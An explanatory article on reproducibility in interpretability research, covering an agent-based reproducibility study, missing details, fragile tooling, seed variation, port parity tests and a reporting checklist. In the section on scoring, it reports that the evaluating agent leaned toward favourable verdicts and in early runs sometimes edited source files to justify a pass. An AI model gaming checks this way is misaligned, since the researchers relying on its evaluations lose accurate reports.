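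Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Bai and colleagues do not report this rate separately for the human-written projects, but those passed 78.9% of checks on average, compared with 75.0% and 75.7% for the two groups of agent-written projects. These averages are compatible with most projects failing at least one check. A project with a 78.9% chance of passing each of 11 independent checks would fail at least one 93% of the time.

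Some failures in the human-written group were serious. A repository for a method that removes concepts from language models lacked code for two of the paper's evaluations, one that trained probes on the model's activations and one that attacked the edited model. In a project on how models track characters' beliefs, a notebook would not open because its file was missing closing brackets. All the failures to generalize were also in this group, partly because the demonstration code often worked only with particular architectures. However, 60% of the human-written projects reported suitable measures of uncertainty, while none of the agent-written ones did.

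In one agent-written project, the finding mostly reproduced but a reported number did not. The project looked for the circuit that completes acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for how well the circuit's outputs correlated with the model's. MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but a score of 0.72, outside the 5% tolerance. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and used them all. The difference appeared in all three of MechEvalAgent's runs, but the human judge missed it.

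The figure of over 90% is a poor estimate of how many findings are wrong. The reproducibility checks also cover unnecessary or repeated code, which may not affect any result. Human judges agreed with the agent's verdict on repeated code in only 30% to 40% of projects.

The scoring rule was also strict, since a check counted as passed only if it passed in all three of MechEvalAgent's evaluations of a project. If each of 11 checks wrongly failed in 2% of runs, and these errors were independent, 49% of flawless projects would fail at least one check. Bai and colleagues had reason to be strict, because the agent tended to resolve ambiguous cases in a project's favor, and in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. Requiring only two passes out of three raised the agent's agreement with the human judges from just above 80% to 89.4%.

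Those judgments are a limited standard because the judges were three of the paper's authors and only one assessed each project, so the study could not measure how often two people would agree. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the judges found, plus 51 others. The judges rated its explanations highly, but some of the extra problems came from different readings of the checklist. The failures it can document precisely, such as a missing script or a notebook that won't open, are stronger evidence than the overall rate. Even a perfect rerun would not prove a method correct. Rerunning ROME's code, for example, would repeat the mismatch between its two keys.

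### Which missing details blocked replication?

Some missing details only delay a replication, especially when there is a published baseline to compare against. Kundu first ran the unedited Qwen model at temperature 1.0, its developers' setting for general text, and it scored 19.6% instead of the expected 7.9%. At 0.6, the temperature in the original evaluation code, it scored 7.8%. Without the published baseline, Kundu might have kept the higher temperature, at which the model loops less and a repair has less to fix. The prompt format mattered just as much. The model's default format turns its reasoning off, and in a short test with that default, none of 256 answers reached the limit. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing the complete logs of every experiment.

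Anthropic's report gives neither the steering strengths nor the baseline probabilities, so Jacopin could search for a strength that worked but could not tell whether it matched the original. The closed model and transcoder were a harder obstacle because no search over settings can replace them, and the same applies to the missing evaluation code in the concept-removal project. Someone could write new code from the paper, but that code might then be the reason for any difference in results.

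Open weights are not enough if their documentation doesn't specify how to use them. Jacopin's earlier program used the wrong hook, after the MLP layer, where three rhyme features seemed to be active, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. Jacopin found the correct hook by checking which activations let the transcoder reconstruct the MLP layer's output. The activations before the layer gave a close match, while those after it did worse than predicting zero. At the correct hook, all three features were exactly 0. The steering experiments had not revealed the error, because they used only the features' output directions.

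Software versions can also affect results. One of Jacopin's main steering results, the probability of an injected word, fell from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights after the software for running the model changed.

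## Why is shared knowledge fragile, and which checks protect it?

To repeat a published analysis, researchers need the original network and software that still runs. Interpretability studies usually draw on the same few networks and tools, so one unusual network or abandoned tool can affect many findings.

### A few networks and a few maintainers

Much of what researchers know about image features comes from InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a Distill article, chose it as an example because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". That makes it suitable for a demonstration but a biased sample, since other image classifiers may be harder to interpret. Researchers still study it, for example in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025). Language-model research relies similarly on GPT-2 and Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues'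 universal neurons, Tigges and colleagues' circuits and Gerasimov and colleagues' SAE features all come from these two families.

Shared examples also make it easy for one group to check and extend another's results. For this reason, OpenAI introduced Microscope in 2020, an online archive with pictures of every neuron in several vision models. A researcher who claimed that an InceptionV1 unit detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector could link to all three units. The links also identified which network the claim was about. In its announcement, OpenAI joked about having to ask which of "the five versions of InceptionV1" someone means.

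It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains Microscope, and OpenAI did not commit to keeping it online in the announcement. If the site disappeared, papers that cite its links would lose part of their evidence. Recreating such an archive is possible but can take hundreds of GPU hours, according to the announcement. *conv2d0 · Channel 0* is a page from one person's browser for viewing InceptionV1's neurons. For each neuron, the browser shows an optimized image and the ten ImageNet examples that activate it most strongly. The browser can replace Microscope's pages only if it uses the same weights, which the name InceptionV1 does not guarantee.

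Lucid, the program that made Microscope's pictures, is no longer under development. Ecosyste.ms lists its repository as archived, with the last code change on February 6, 2023. The *Lucid* README says that the program does not support TensorFlow 2 and that its volunteer maintainers cannot offer much technical help. Researchers can instead use Lucent, a port of Lucid, but the *torch lucent* README describes it as "pre-alpha" and unaffiliated with Lucid's developers. Gorton had to modify Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 before using it.

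TransformerLens is under active development, but it has depended on very few people. Its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used the funding site Manifund to ask for $10,000 for two months of work on the new loading system and $3,000 for an assistant. The full goal of $30,000 would have covered Meyer's work for the rest of 2025. One supporter counted over 500 public code repositories that rely on the library, including some from Meta and Apollo Research. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens but was no longer closely involved, paid for the two months of work. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

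Meyer then needed to step back. Larson, who had begun contributing only in the fall of 2025, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 two months later. The plan to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version is not yet official, but the removal would affect most older TransformerLens code. The old hook names may disappear at the same time. Researchers can keep an old analysis running by installing the old version, as long as it still works with the other software on their machines.

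Opening the code of a shared archive makes it less dependent on its original developers. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the developers of Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing language model features, stopped most other major work for about two months to open its code. Other people can now run their own copy, although they would also need the data.

### Could a circuit be an accident of training?

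A finding can also be fragile because it describes a single trained network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, point out that most circuit studies examine one model and often one checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained with another seed, or earlier in training. Unless they check, they cannot tell whether the circuit is general or an "implementation detail" of one training run.

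When researchers compare several seeds, they are deciding what needs explaining. If they average over seeds, they treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to make that choice deliberately. They also argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong kind of claim for a scientific theory, because another run may use a different neuron.

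Their clearest example is neurons that respond to only one class of image. These neurons looked promising to interpret, but a 2021 study found that they harmed the network's performance, and a 2023 study traced them to an early stage of training. Researchers who saw only the final checkpoint could easily have mistaken them for part of the mechanism. The example supports examining several checkpoints more than it supports examining several seeds, because a leftover from early training could appear in every run.

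Induction heads are the paper's main example of success. A 2022 study found that they form at the same time as models get better at learning from examples in the prompt. But later studies found that this ability can be limited to early training, and that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorized a task. Researchers discovered these limits only because they studied the heads throughout training and in different settings.

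The position paper shows that one checkpoint cannot establish a general claim, but not that most published circuits are accidents. Findings such as the early appearance of previous-token heads in every Pythia run suggest that some are not.

### The shortage of seeds

Most models have no retrained versions to compare. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues wrote that they decided against training several copies of each model because it would be "ruinously expensive". They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

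Most of that money would go to the largest models. The paper lists the GPU hours for each size, and 25 runs of all eight sizes add up to 3.4 million hours. At $10 million, that is about $2.94 per hour, which gives these approximate costs:

| Pythia model | GPU hours per run | Cost of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | $37,000 |
| 160M | 1,030 | $76,000 |
| 410M | 2,540 | $187,000 |
| 1.4B | 7,120 | $523,000 |
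| 12B | 72,300 | $5.3 million |
| All eight sizes | 136,070 | $10 million |

The three smallest models account for only 3% of the total. This helps explain how van der Wal and colleagues could later train models with extra seeds, and why they trained none larger than 410 million parameters.

Sharing the networks also saves other researchers from repeating the training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 training runs of BERT, an older language model from Google, for this reason. Other researchers have released GPT-2 models with five seeds each. But a single bad run can weaken a small collection. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out one GPT-2 Medium seed because of a known problem and used the remaining four. Leaving out a run is safe if the reason has nothing to do with the result, as with a documented training fault.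 Otherwise, researchers could discard the networks that contradict their claim.

Trott replies that being hard to investigate doesn't make a question less important. The problem is worse than the objection suggests, because companies and laboratories train models for their own purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. But researchers can still use Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need every kind of data for every question. For example, a study of where a type of head forms needs several networks but no intermediate checkpoints.

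This reply works well for mechanisms that small models have, but less well for abilities that appear only in models too expensive to retrain. Researchers can compare different models instead, but then the architecture and training data change too. Otherwise, they have to limit the claim to the network they studied.

### When one network is enough

Such a limited claim can be worth making. Psychologists distinguish between research that describes an individual case and research that looks for general laws, and Trott accepts that generalization is not a concern for the first kind. If millions of people use a model, knowing why it gives dangerous advice is useful even if a retrained copy would give it for a different reason. Biderman and colleagues also acknowledge in their position paper that such explanations help companies with product assurance and legal compliance.

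Trott objects that interpretability researchers mostly seem to want general laws. In a passage Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that would hold across models. They wrote that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year. A claim about one network likewise stops applying when the developer replaces the weights.

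Automation could reduce this problem by letting researchers analyze every new model from scratch. Trott thinks a theory of generalization would still be useful, because researchers would need a vocabulary to describe how thousands of analyzed models resemble each other. Automated analysis also has to be reliable on each model, and circuit discovery often gives different results when researchers repeat it on the same weights.

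A study of one network therefore needs to be reproduced on the same weights, but not on networks trained from other seeds. If the study uses a port, it also needs evidence that the port computes the same thing as the original.

### Checking a port layer by layer

A parity test that compares activations after each layer can locate an error as well as detect it. An early error carries forward, so it helps to run each ported layer a second time on the original program's activations. Suppose the largest differences are these:

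| Layer | Port runs normally | Layer receives the original's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.000001 |

The fault is in layer 3. Layer 4 has the largest difference in the normal run, but it works correctly when it receives the right input.

The test checks only the code that its inputs run. A short prompt, for example, cannot reveal an error in code that runs only on long texts. The test would also miss an error in the original program, like the one in ROME's code.

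In TransformerLens, a mismatch can come from running the model (the forward pass) or from processing its weights. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the developers test each model in three forms: with the original weights, with the old hook names but unprocessed weights, and with both the old names and processed weights. They also keep processed and unprocessed HookedTransformer models for reference. An error that appears only in the third form comes from the weight processing. The documentation also warns users not to switch on compatibility mode twice, for example by rerunning a notebook cell, because the library would process the weights again.

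Version 3.0 also has a test suite that compares the outputs of each architecture's adapter with Hugging Face's. The suite can still miss a misplaced hook, because the hook may read the wrong activation without changing the output.

### Quick tests on loading

Dumas's library, nnterp, runs its tests automatically, so a user does not have to suspect a problem first. When it loads a model, it checks that

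- activations have the expected shapes,
- attention probabilities add up to 1,
- changing an activation affects the output, and
- skipping layers preserves causality.

These tests are good at catching structural changes, such as the one in transformers 4.54. They don't compare activations with reference values, so they can miss a hook in the wrong place, like the one in Jacopin's earlier program. In many transformers, the activations before and after an MLP layer have the same shape, and changing either would affect the output. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

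### Comparing two programs operation by operation

A more ambitious method tries to establish that two programs compute the same function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents EMERGE, which compares models in Hugging Face's transformers library with the same models in vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Neither transformers nor vLLM is an interpretability tool, but many interpretability libraries wrap Hugging Face's code.

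EMERGE represents each program as a graph of operations, runs both on the same input and looks for intermediate values that match. It then looks for a general rule that explains each match. In GPT-2, for example, Hugging Face computes one step as

addmm(b, a, c) = b + ac,

while vLLM stores the weight matrix c in transposed form (with rows and columns swapped) and uses a different operation:

linear(a, cᵀ, b) = ac + b.

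EMERGE infers that the two steps are interchangeable, tests this rule and treats them as the same from then on. It continues until it has matched the final outputs or can go no further, in which case it reports the earliest unexplained mismatch.

Across five correct pairs of models, EMERGE used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. It proved 64 of them with a logic solver. It could check the other 22 only on random inputs, mostly because they involved fast, specialized operations whose inner workings it could not analyze, so a successful comparison is not a complete proof. Each comparison took between 11 seconds and about six minutes.

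Zhan and colleagues also tested EMERGE on 13 known bugs. It detected 10, compared with 7 for an earlier tool, and traced 6 of them to the exact operation. Two of the three it missed were in code that the test inputs did not activate, and the third was in weight loading, which happens outside the graph.

EMERGE also found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. In one, both Hugging Face and vLLM ignored a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention scores when they used certain faster methods of computing attention. The error does not appear with the default method, so it probably affected few interpretability studies. But a wrapper around Hugging Face's code would inherit it, and a parity test against that code would still pass.

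By default, EMERGE looks for values that match within a tolerance of 0.01, but the position-encoding error in TransformerBridge was only about 0.005. EMERGE might still catch such an error when it tests the rule, but a match at this tolerance is weak evidence on its own. Mixture-of-experts models are also difficult for EMERGE because each input activates only some of the experts. EMERGE extracts the graphs with a PyTorch tool, so it could not compare Lucent with Lucid, which runs in TensorFlow.

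### Checking a finding on other weights

None of these checks shows whether a finding survives retraining. That requires several networks, and the number of seeds limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a finding holds in a share p of all possible training runs, the probability that it appears in all n tested runs is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

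| Seeds tested, all successful | Lowest compatible share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 25 | 89% |

Nine successes out of nine are good evidence that a finding is common, but it could still fail in about a quarter of runs. This estimate applies only to runs with the same training recipe. Running more seeds also cannot correct a faulty analysis program, which might produce the same false finding in every network.

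Researchers also need to know how much the result varies when they repeat the analysis on one network. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds and 0.15 across repeated analyses of the same weights. If the two sources of variation are independent and each network was analyzed once, the networks themselves account for a standard deviation of only

√(0.20² − 0.15²) ≈ 0.13.

Without the repeated analyses, a researcher would overestimate how much the networks differ.

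Finally, researchers should decide what counts as a match before looking at the new networks. A model the size of GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If each unrelated head has a 1% chance of passing some test by accident, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 76%.

Finding one such head in a retrained network would mean little. A stricter threshold or a comparison with a randomly initialized network would make the test more informative.

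Trott's five kinds of correspondence can help researchers choose a criterion. But if they try all five and report only the one that worked, they give themselves five chances to succeed. A fixed criterion can still be a poor one, since a rule based only on attention patterns could match heads that affect the output differently.

### What a paper should report

A paper that includes the following details would let readers repeat the analysis and judge how far its claims extend:

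- **Network:** the source, revision and file hash of the weights, with the training step and seed if known.
- **Software:** the versions of all libraries, the numerical precision, the hooks and any weight processing.
- **Port:** the largest differences from the original program, layer by layer, and the inputs used to measure them.
- **Reference data:** a few inputs with their saved activations, so that others can test a new port after the original software stops working.
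- **Noise:** the variation between repeated analyses of the same weights.
- **Other networks:** every seed and checkpoint tested, including failures and exclusions, and the match criterion with the date it was fixed.
- **Scope:** whether the claim is about one checkpoint, one architecture and training recipe, or networks in general.
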